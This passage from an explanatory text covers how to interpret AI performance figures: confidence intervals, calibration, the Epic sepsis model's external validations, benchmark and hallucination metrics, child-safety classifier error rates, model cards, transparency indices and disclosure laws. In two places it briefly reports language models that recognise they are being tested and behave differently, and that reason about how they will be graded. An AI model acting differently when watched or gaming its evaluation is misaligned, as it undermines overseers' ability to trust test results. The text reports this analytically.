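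where p̂ is the rate in the test and n is the number of patients. For 90 of 100, this gives an interval of roughly 83 to 94%. If many developers ran such tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The interval for specificity is narrower, at 88 to 92%, because the test included 900 healthy patients.

Small subgroups give much wider intervals. Suppose ten of the ill patients were under 30, and the network flagged seven of them. The interval around that 70% rate runs from roughly 40 to 89%, so the network could be failing young patients badly or nearly matching its 90% rate. If it had flagged 70 of 100 ill patients under 30, the interval would be 60 to 78%, and the developer could be fairly confident that the network does worse for young patients.

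The network also wrongly flagged 12 of the 60 healthy patients over 80. The interval for this rate is 12 to 32%, which is above the 10% rate for healthy patients of all ages. But a developer who checks 20 subgroups should expect about one interval to exclude the true rate by chance. Testing more patients over 80 would be sensible before concluding that the classifier wrongly flags them more often.

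A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which patients ended up in the test. At the third hospital, the network flags 60% of X-rays that show the disease, far below the interval of 83 to 94%. The developer calculated the interval correctly, but it applies only to patients and scanners like those in the test, and the third hospital has different scanners.

### What a score of 0.7 means

A doctor can safely read a score of 0.7 from the network as a 70% chance of disease only if the model is *calibrated*, so that about 70 of every 100 X-rays with scores near 0.7 show the disease. A model can be good at ranking patients and still be badly calibrated. Halving every score of a calibrated model would not change the order of the patients or the AUROC, but a patient with a 70% chance of disease would have a score of 0.35.

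Calibration also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose the scores are well calibrated where one patient in ten is ill. At the screening clinic, where one in a hundred is ill, the odds of disease before the X-ray are 11 times lower, so a score of 0.5 means about an 8% chance of disease. The clinic can correct the scores with this calculation if it knows what fraction of its patients are ill, and if its ill patients' X-rays look like those of the original ill patients and its healthy patients' X-rays look like those of the original healthy ones.

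### Validation at other hospitals

The developer's test was an *internal* validation, because the 1,000 test X-rays came from the same two hospitals as the training data. Such a test can reveal that a network has only memorised its training images. An *external* validation uses data from another place or is done by an independent party. It can reveal problems caused by distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on in practice.

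If only the share of ill patients changes, sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and a hospital can calculate the new predictive values. If the scanners change, or the patients have milder disease, sensitivity itself may change, and someone has to measure it again. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI for detecting sepsis, reports that a model's figures also depend strongly on how researchers define a case.

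Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, released a model to warn doctors of it, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested it on patients at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that the developer had reported. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range across external validations from 0.47, which is slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

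One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that relies on these orders can score well in a test without giving doctors new information.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital system can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They collected the scores as the model produced them during actual care. At each site they set the threshold so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases, with these results:

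| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

This time the external results were close to or better than the AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported at its own three test sites. The new version also did better than the original at every site. On the same patients, the original had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14% of its alerts were correct. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version in August 2025.

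The differences between the four health systems are too large to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for each AUROC extends only about 0.01 either way. They also make it risky to use another hospital's figures. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have missed more than the intended 40% of sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the fewest false alarms per healthy patient, but its alerts were correct less often than Oregon's because far fewer of its patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues advise each institution to validate the model on its own patients.

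The figures also depend on what researchers count as a prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and in the table, a visit counts as flagged if any score before the onset of sepsis passed the threshold. When Wong and colleagues instead tested whether each score correctly predicted sepsis within four hours, sensitivity fell to 25 to 44%, and only 2 to 4% of high scores were correct. Staff who responded to every high score would have to check 24 to 69 of them to find one case. A hospital can reduce this burden by silencing repeat alerts for some hours.

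On the developer's advice, the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of evaluation and had no blood count by then. This excluded 10 to 30% of sepsis visits, depending on the site, so the table does not show how well the model would do for them.

A correct alert is of little use if the doctor has already noticed the problem. Wong and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics. The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, and the typical correct alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that sign. Earlier alerts could benefit patients, but the study did not test whether patients lived longer as a result.

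### Scores of general models

An X-ray classifier has one task, so its test can resemble its use quite closely. A chatbot can write code, answer questions about history or draft a letter, and no test covers everything people do with it. Developers therefore report scores on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) found that developers often run the same benchmark with different versions, tools or settings, which makes the scores hard to compare.

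ARC-AGI-3 is a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models, and 70.3% on the standard setup. ARC Prize, which runs the test, verified the perfect score. Both scores are correct, but the 70.3% is the fairer basis for a comparison with models that took the test on the standard setup. A rival that scored 80% on that setup would have outperformed Astra, but would look worse if compared with the 100%. The 100% shows what Astra can do with software suited to it, which is useful to a company that will build such software.

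A percentage can also mislead because readers assume the wrong denominator. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. This does not mean that 59% of its answers were false. The firm looks only at the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining:

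hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

Suppose a model with this 59% hallucination rate answers 50 of 100 questions correctly. Of the other 50, it gets about 30 wrong and declines about 20, so about 37% of its answers are false. If it answered 80 questions correctly, it would get about 12 of the other 20 wrong, and only about 13% of its answers would be false. The hallucination rate is the same in both cases because it measures how a model behaves when it does not know the answer. A user judging an answer needs the share of answers that are wrong, just as a flagged patient needs the positive predictive value rather than the specificity.

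The same problem arises with safety tests. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that the company's safeguards caught 658 of 685 rule-breaking images (96.1%) in the standard mode, but only 406 of 464 (87.5%) in a mode that reasons before it draws. These rates alone don't show which mode is safer, because the reasoning mode produced far fewer rule-breaking images in the first place, 6.7% of all images compared with 22%. The share of all images that broke the rules and got past the safeguards was a little under 1% in both modes, 27 of 3,112 in the standard mode and 58 of 6,944 in the reasoning mode. Readers can work this out because OpenAI published the counts. The company also warns that it wrote the prompts to provoke violations, so the figures do not show how often ordinary users would see such images.

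The choice of prompts can reverse an audit's verdict. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for stereotypes about Christian and Muslim men and women. They used four kinds of prompt and a limit of 5%, which they describe as typical for an audit. When they asked the model to continue a story, stereotyped words appeared in more than 5% of its outputs for all four groups. When they asked for a memo from a personnel department, the rate was below the limit for all four. An auditor would therefore have failed the model using only stories but passed it using only memos. Vladimirova and colleagues add that many auditors discard cases where the model refuses to answer. Such audits will not detect whether a model refuses one group's requests more often than another's.

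Some benchmarks become less informative as models improve. If one model solves 480 of 500 tasks and another solves 485, their confidence intervals are about 94 to 97% and 95 to 98%, so the scores alone do not show which model is better. SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems from real software projects, had more serious faults. OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests the company audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises a model's score and faulty tests lower it, but there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and nobody can correct a score for them without knowing how much each contributed.

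The X-ray classifier receives only an image, so it gives the same X-ray the same score in a test and in a clinic. A language model, however, may recognise from the text it reads that it is being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has observed this in its own tests and has acknowledged that it lowers confidence in the results. Testers cannot remove this kind of distribution shift by collecting more test cases, because each new case may be just as recognisable. A model that refuses every dangerous request in a test it recognises might refuse fewer in ordinary use, so its score is weaker evidence of how it will behave there than the same score from a test it cannot recognise.

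### Error rates for a child-safety classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. A model card is a structured document on a model's use, data, test results and limits. Platforms can find known images by comparing digital fingerprints, but they need a classifier to find new ones. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls this the first model card for such a classifier. ROOST makes free safety software and was one of OpenAI's partners in the launch, so its praise for the card is not independent.

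OpenAI compared its new classifier with its existing tool on images that users had uploaded. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports the company's estimate that switching to the new classifier would cut the number of flagged images by 48%, with little change in the number of abusive images found, and that flagged images would be about twice as likely to show abuse. The last figure follows from the other two, because if the number of correct flags stays the same while total flags fall to 52%, each flag is 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be correct. The share of correct flags could have risen from 2 to 4% or from 40 to 80%, and a platform that has to hire reviewers needs to know which.

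Three companies that tried the classifier early reported percentages that measure different things. Reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as new abuse images, which is a positive predictive value for those flags only. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children, which is a sensitivity. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. The ban rate depends on the company's rules as well as the classifier, so it does not mean three flags in four were wrong.

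ROOST notes that OpenAI's card explains why precision on a test set can differ greatly from precision on real traffic. In an invented example, a classifier detects 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test set with 1,000 images of each kind, it makes 900 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so 99% of its flags are right. On a platform where 100 of every million uploads are abusive, it finds 90 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 harmless images, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right.

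If a platform knows a classifier's error rates at different thresholds and can estimate how much abuse occurs on its service, it can make this calculation before switching the classifier on. It can then choose a threshold and decide how many human reviewers it needs. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some classifiers learn from real abuse images, while others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The second kind can miss an image in which the child's face is not visible. A platform therefore cannot assume that the error rates of OpenAI's classifier apply to another company's product.

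The card also gives results by estimated age, race and sex. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the classifier detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black people, compared with 84.5 to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images are representative, the classifier is more likely to miss abuse of Black children. A platform that knows this can lower its threshold and accept more false flags, or look for other ways to find the images the classifier misses.

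However, it cannot find out whether a competing classifier would protect these children better, because no other developer has published comparable figures. Rodriguez and colleagues, one of whom works at ROOST, think similar gaps probably exist in other products. In its card, OpenAI calls for a shared, independent benchmark, which would allow direct comparison.

The 61.3% figure also doesn't show why the detection rate is so low. The training data might contain too few images of Black children, or their images in the test might be darker or less sharp than the others. More training images could solve the first problem but might do little about the second. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to change the training data or compare images of similar quality, as the engineer did with the X-ray scanners. Rodriguez and colleagues say OpenAI should be expected to investigate the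 causes. They also point out that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, so the result for this group may conceal differences within it.

OpenAI has not tested the classifier on video. A platform could run it on frames, but video frames are often blurred, and detection rates for photographs do not measure how many abusive videos the classifier would miss. To find out, the platform would need a labelled set of such videos, which is hard to obtain because possessing this material is a crime in most countries.

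## What published model documentation contains and leaves out

OpenAI's card for its child-safety classifier is a model card, a type of document that Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They wanted developers to publish a record of one or two pages with every trained model. They observed that systematic faults in commercial systems were discovered only after people had started using them. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition did not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women, which buyers had no document to warn them about.

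Researchers have since proposed similar documents for datasets and for whole services, and AI laboratories publish much longer reports with their major models. The EU and California now require some of this information by law.

### The nine sections of a model card

Mitchell and colleagues suggest nine sections. The right-hand column shows how the developer of the X-ray classifier might fill them in.

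| Section | What it covers | X-ray classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact address | Version 1, a neural network that gives each image a score between 0 and 1 |
| Intended use | Purposes and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Flags chest X-rays that may show one disease, for a radiologist to check; not for other diseases |
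| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may affect performance | Age, sex, scanner and exposure time; the test compared only age and sex |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, thresholds, uncertainty | Sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold, with 95% intervals |
| Evaluation data | Source of the test data, reasons for choosing them, preparation | 1,000 X-rays from two hospitals, 100 of them with the disease |
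| Training data | The same facts about the training data, where possible | 200,000 labelled X-rays from the same two hospitals |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Flags 90 of 100 ill patients and 90 of 900 healthy ones, including 12 of the 60 healthy patients over 80 |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | A missed case may delay treatment |
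| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice | No test at other hospitals; try it on local patients before use |

The section on factors might have been the most useful to the third hospital. Mitchell and colleagues ask the developer to list every factor likely to affect performance and the factors the test compared, and to explain any difference between the two lists. An honest developer would have written that the scanner may matter and that nobody had tried the network on other scanners. The hospital could not have learned from this that the detection rate would fall to 60%, but it would have had a reason to run its own test.

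Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting results for combinations of groups because totals for each group can hide a problem. They cite a 1976 case in which Emma DeGraffenreid sued General Motors, alleging discrimination against Black women, and lost. The judges replied that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so the totals for women and for Black people hid the fact that Black women got neither kind of job.

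The format asks for less about training data, and it has allowed developers to keep trade secrets from the beginning. Mitchell and colleagues write in their template that this information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and in such cases they request only basic facts, such as how the data are distributed across groups. In one of their two sample cards, for a program that scores online comments for toxicity, they list the training data as proprietary but disclose that they include comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the New York Times.

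All nine sections of a model card contain what Edwards and Veale call model-centric information, but none requires a summary of how the model generally turns inputs into outputs. Mitchell and colleagues mention heat maps and similar methods only as possible additions. They also concede that a card's accuracy depends on its author's integrity, and they recommend outside audits.

### Datasheets and FactSheets

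*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a separate document for each dataset, called a datasheet after the sheets that come with electronic components. The dataset's creators answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses suit it, how they distribute it, and who maintains it.

For the 200,000 X-rays, the answers would include which machines took the images, who labelled them, what errors the labels contain, whether the two hospitals' patients resemble patients elsewhere, and whether the patients agreed to this use of their images. A buyer could compare the listed machines with its own before paying.

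Gebru and colleagues want people, not software, to fill in the datasheet. They recommend reading the questions before collecting any data, while plans can still change. When they tested the questions with product teams at two large US technology companies, the teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions grouped in one section, so the researchers spread these questions across the other sections. After consulting lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

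Customers often buy a service that contains several models. A speech translation service, for example, may use one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and another to speak the result. *FactSheets*, a proposal from IBM (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), therefore recommends a document about the complete service, because components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. A hospital might clean up its X-rays with a program that works well for human readers but erases the faint shadows that a classifier needs, and separate cards for the two programs would not reveal this problem.

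A FactSheet covers purpose and performance, like a model card, and adds safety, security and provenance. Safety includes how the service handles data unlike its training data, security includes resistance to deliberate attacks, and provenance is the history of how the supplier built it. Arnold and colleagues took the idea from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests itself. Arnold and colleagues accept this for a young industry but do not want suppliers to choose the measures and test conditions, because a supplier could pick the ones that make its service look best.

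### System cards

Large AI laboratories now publish a system card with each major model. The card mostly covers the model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards. In September 2026, the system cards that Campsie and colleagues collected averaged about 30,700 words. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website from the same project, lists the card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

A long system card can still omit basic facts about a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Yet *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' architecture, number of parameters (weights), training data and training methods as undisclosed.

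Tests of behaviour take up much of the documentation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, has a section on alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Six days later, OpenAI revised the section to explain, among other things, which tests it had built after training. A test that did not exist during training cannot have shaped the model, so a good result on it is better evidence of how the model will behave in new situations. OpenAI also added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

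In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that these models have the strongest overall cybersecurity abilities of any it has released. Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests in the card, including ExploitBench and OSS-Fuzz. This comparison shows Anthropic's progress but does not help a customer choose between Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also refers readers to a separate risk report from August, so even the 300-page card may not be the whole record.

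Laboratories also differ in the evidence they offer about a model's internal workings. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, reviewed documents for five leading models of late 2025. Anthropic's report on Claude 4.5 included interpretability studies, which examine a network's internal computations. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 included the most extensive safety tests, some by outside organisations. Google's documents for Gemini 3 had sections on training data and architecture.

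The GPT-6 Astra card covers cases in which the model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI looks for these cases in the chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer. This text can reveal a good deal, but it is an output of the network, so it shows how the network reached an answer only if it matches the computation that produced the answer.

Cards can also change after publication. Two days after releasing the June card, Anthropic corrected figures that named Mythos instead of Fable, and changed which setting it reported as Fable 5's best on one benchmark. Anyone who relies on a figure from a system card should therefore check the change log.

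### How much developers fill in

Most models do not come from large laboratories. Many developers share theirs on the website Hugging Face, where Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 models as of October 2022. About 43% had a model card, and these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program searched the 32,111 cards for keywords that indicated each section:

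| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The average card had 191 words. Developers probably wrote about training so often because they already had the settings on file, whereas an evaluation section requires someone to run tests. The keyword search also could not measure whether a section was useful. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 appeared to be the same standard text, inserted by a model-building tool.

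Liang and colleagues also tested whether documentation affects use. One of them wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had short cards or none, taking about 40 minutes for each. They compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the change with downloads of 92 similar models, and found a moderate increase. Writing down what people already know about a model therefore takes little time and may attract users, though finding out what nobody has measured can take much longer.

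Mamirov and colleagues analysed 100 more recent cards from the same site. Over 90% covered architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety tests, 60% bias and fairness, and 20% interpretability. They write that coverage of safety-critical topics often falls below 50%, but interpretability is the only topic for which they report a figure that low. Many cards mentioned safety, bias or limitations without describing them in any depth. The cards also used 947 different section titles, including 97 for information about usage, which makes the cards hard to compare.

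Liang and colleagues examined every card on the site, including those of hobbyists, and found an evaluation section in 15.4% of them. Mamirov and colleagues examined a small selection and found evaluation metrics in over 90%. Because the samples differ, the rise does not show that documentation improved that much.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In January 2026, 498 of them had a model card and 75.2% had safety-related content, but only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, which states what users may not do with the model. Many safety statements were general warnings that a model "may generate harmful content", with no description of the tests or failures behind them.

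Among the top 500 models that Chae and colleagues studied, a model's popularity barely predicted how thoroughly its card covered safety and governance. The developer's identity predicted it much better. Liang and colleagues found fuller cards for popular models, but they compared the most popular models with all the others, so the two findings are compatible.

Chae and colleagues also found that developers rarely disclose in a standard way whether another model influenced theirs, for example by generating training data. Users may therefore have no warning of hidden effects such as the obsession with cats that one model passed to another.

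### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 89.4% of them before they discussed the rest. Some of the results were:

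| Information about the company's main model | Companies that disclose it, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests done before release | 4 |
| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Detailed description of the architecture | 5 |
| Size of the training data | 5 |
| Overlap between training and test data | 0 |

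Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, received no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Companies publish more about abilities than about risks, and Wan and colleagues suggest this is because high scores on ability tests help sell a model, while reporting its risks may invite lawsuits.

The zero in the last row affects how readers should interpret the ability scores. Suppose 50 of the 100 X-rays of ill patients in the classifier's test were also in its training data, and the network had memorised and flagged all 50. It would then have flagged only 40 of the 50 new X-rays, or 80% rather than the published 90%. Readers cannot make this correction without knowing the overlap.

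The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The 2024 and 2025 scores are not directly comparable, because only nine indicators stayed the same, the researchers made some of the others stricter, and the set of companies changed. Under the stricter indicators, for example, describing a language model's ability as "text generation" no longer earned a point. Still, some disclosures did disappear. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, and in 2025 it did not.

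Transparency scores also depend on what the scorer counts. Wan and colleagues gave xAI 14 points out of 100, while Mamirov and colleagues' automated system, which uses three language models to judge public documents, gave it about 80%. Errors by those models or newer documents may explain some of the gap, but the two schemes also use different weights. Wan and colleagues assign 34 of their 100 indicators to the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power. In the automated scheme, safety tests and critical risks make up 45% of the score. A company could disclose nothing about its training data, data processing, architecture, hardware or energy use and still score 80% (100 − 7 − 6 − 4 − 2 − 1).

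### What EU and Californian law require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them for regulators and for companies that build products on them. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 includes a Model Documentation Form that developers can use for this. The form covers architecture, number of parameters, training process, data, computing power and energy use. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can request the information they need from it. Those companies receive a smaller part, and the public has no right to see the form.

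The other document, a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, is public. The European Commission's template asks for the main sources of data, including public datasets, licensed data, web pages, user data and text or images generated by other models. For web pages, a large developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took from them. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

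OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is dated 2 September, the day before the system card. In it, OpenAI states that the model is not a modified version of an earlier one, and that the information on types and quantities of data also applies to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If a later release behaves differently, readers therefore cannot tell from this version of the summary whether a change in the data was responsible.

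California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data (Orr, 2026, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*). The summary must address twelve categories, including the types of data, how the developer acquired and cleaned them, and whether they include personal information, copyrighted works or synthetic data.

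Early filings were vague. OpenAI's filing lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. A novelist cannot tell from this list whether OpenAI used her books. xAI challenged the law in court, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the US Constitution. A federal court in California ruled against xAI in March 2026, and as of late October xAI was appealing.

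Many models fall outside the rules on safety disclosure. Chae and colleagues note that the AI Act requires developers to disclose safety risks mainly for models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and that a separate Californian law on frontier models does so mainly for those above 10²⁶. The X-ray classifier is neither general-purpose nor generative, so neither the AI Act's general-purpose rules nor AB 2013 would require its developer to publish a summary of its training data.

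### What a list of datasets leaves out

Orr argues that even a much more detailed list would not be enough to hold developers to account. People create datasets through a series of improvised decisions, and the finished documentation makes these look like an orderly plan. A list shows what a dataset contains, but not why its creators included that material, what they rejected, or who could have objected. Orr applies the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's phrase "transparency theater" to disclosures that satisfy a rule without giving anyone the means to challenge a company.

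His main example is the web crawler, a program that moves from page to page and collects text. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run their own, but outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or prioritise them. Research on other crawlers has found that such methods can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. The phrase "publicly available internet sources" would accurately describe a collection with these biases or one with quite different biases.

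The X-ray developer faces similar choices. Suppose two doctors labelled every image and the developer discarded the ones they disagreed on. The training data would then contain few borderline cases, which might explain why the network does badly on patients with mild disease. The description "200,000 labelled X-rays from two hospitals" would still be accurate, but it would not mention the discarded images.

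Orr's criticism applies more strongly to the legal summaries than to datasheets. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators why they made the dataset, how they chose a sample from a larger set and whether they removed anything. They recommend answering these questions during the work. Creators who do so have less opportunity to tidy up the story afterwards. A datasheet written after the model is finished lacks this advantage.

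Reasons are also harder to check than lists of contents. A publisher can compare a list of internet domains with its own websites, but it can hardly verify a company's statement that it chose pages "for quality". To make such a statement useful, the company would have to publish the rule that its crawler or filter followed, or let an auditor run the rule on sample pages. Orr's argument is therefore a reason to ask companies for more information in addition to lists.

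### Withheld, unmeasured and unknown information

An empty field in a document can mean that the developer is withholding the information, that nobody has measured it, or that nobody knows how to find it out. Each case has a different remedy, so a reader who wants the information has to know which one applies.

OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is a well-known early case of a developer withholding information about a model. It gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training computation, data or training method, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons. OpenAI knew these details and could have published them.

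Nobody had measured the X-ray classifier's detection rate at the third hospital before it was tested there, so no law could have made the developer disclose it, although a law could have required the test. Similar gaps are common for large models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, and that no standardized data exist for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time.

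Even the developer usually does not know why a model produced a particular output, and only better methods of analysing networks could reveal the reason. This may be why so few of the cards that Mamirov and colleagues studied discuss interpretability, although some developers may not have tried existing methods.

Readers can't always tell whether a company withheld information or never had it. The index gives a point to companies that measure and disclose the overlap between their training and test data. No company earned the point, but some may have measured the overlap without disclosing it, and others may never have checked. A developer may also lack information that another company holds. For example, a developer that rents computers may not know how much energy they used. Wan and colleagues therefore gave credit in the 2025 edition to companies that said they lacked such information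 and named the supplier.

Craver's advice to mark the gaps in an incomplete explanation also applies here, because a marked gap does less harm. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest that when a developer cannot determine a risk, the card should list it as considered but unknown. A developer could write "Not tested on other scanners" and "we do not disclose the source of the images" in one line each, and a hospital would then know whether to run a test or ask for a confidential answer.

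### Reasons for secrecy

Competition is the most obvious reason to withhold information. Companies spend enormous sums on data and computing power, and a rival could save money on its own training by using the details of a successful run. But Wan and colleagues doubt that competition explains most of the secrecy, because companies in the same market disclose such different amounts. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall and received every point for data, computing power and other resources. It even reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build.

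IBM's example shows that a company can disclose this much and stay in business, but disclosure could harm the leading laboratories more. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may value openness more than having the strongest model. A laboratory whose main advantage is an unpublished training method has more to lose from disclosure.

Security is a good reason to withhold some facts, such as a working method for getting around a model's safeguards, but a weaker reason to withhold general information. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their models' weights from theft. They included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other information. Companies also have a reason not to publish test questions, since later models may learn the answers in training. A company can avoid this by sharing the questions only with an independent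 tester.

Copyright lawsuits give companies a strong motive to be vague about their training data. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one. The risk of such lawsuits is a weak argument against a legal duty to disclose. Disclosure increases that risk by helping authors and publishers find out whether a company used their work, which is one purpose of the duty.

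Confidential disclosure can reconcile some of these interests. The Model Documentation Form gives regulators facts that competitors do not see. Similarly, the EU court's judgment on credit scores lets a court or authority examine a trade secret before deciding what to reveal. Confidential disclosure is less helpful to a hospital, a researcher or a novelist, who must trust the regulator to ask the right questions and act on the answers.

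The case for publication is also stronger for some facts than for others. The exact number of parameters would rarely help a user predict a model's mistakes. Knowing how much the training and test data overlap would help every reader interpret the published scores, and a company could report that overlap as a percentage for each benchmark without revealing where its data came from or how it trained the model.

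## Partial explanations of a model's inner workings and how their completeness is measured

Few developers describe in a model card how their network computes its outputs. Researchers have several ways to find out, and they often give a percentage for how much they have explained. These percentages measure different things, and none is the share of the network that anyone understands. A score of 90% may mean that a simpler model gave the same answers as the network for 90% of inputs, that a small part of the network did a task 90% as well as the whole, or that replacing a layer with an approximation reduced performance only a tenth as much as removing the layer.

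### Fidelity of stand-in models

One way to explain an opaque network is to build a simpler model that imitates it, such as a formula or a short list of rules, and explain that instead. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) defines fidelity as how accurately the simpler model imitates the original. It is measured like accuracy, but with the network's answers counted as correct. A simpler model of the X-ray classifier therefore has to reproduce the classifier's mistakes to be fully faithful. In the developer's test, the classifier flagged 180 patients, 90 of whom were healthy. A simpler model that cleared those 90 would diagnose patients more accurately but have lower fidelity.

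Guidotti and colleagues distinguish global interpretability, where a person can follow the whole logic of a model, from local interpretability, where a person can understand only the reasons for one decision. A local stand-in has to match the network only for inputs similar to the one in question. Suppose a patient's X-ray has a shadow 10 mm wide and the network gives it a score of 0.70. An engineer edits the image to make the shadow slightly wider or narrower, and finds that the scores roughly fit the formula 0.1 × width − 0.3. The engineer then tries much smaller and larger shadows:

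| Width of the shadow | Network's score | Formula's score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 mm | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 8 mm | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 mm | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 12 mm | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| 20 mm | 0.30 | 1.70 |

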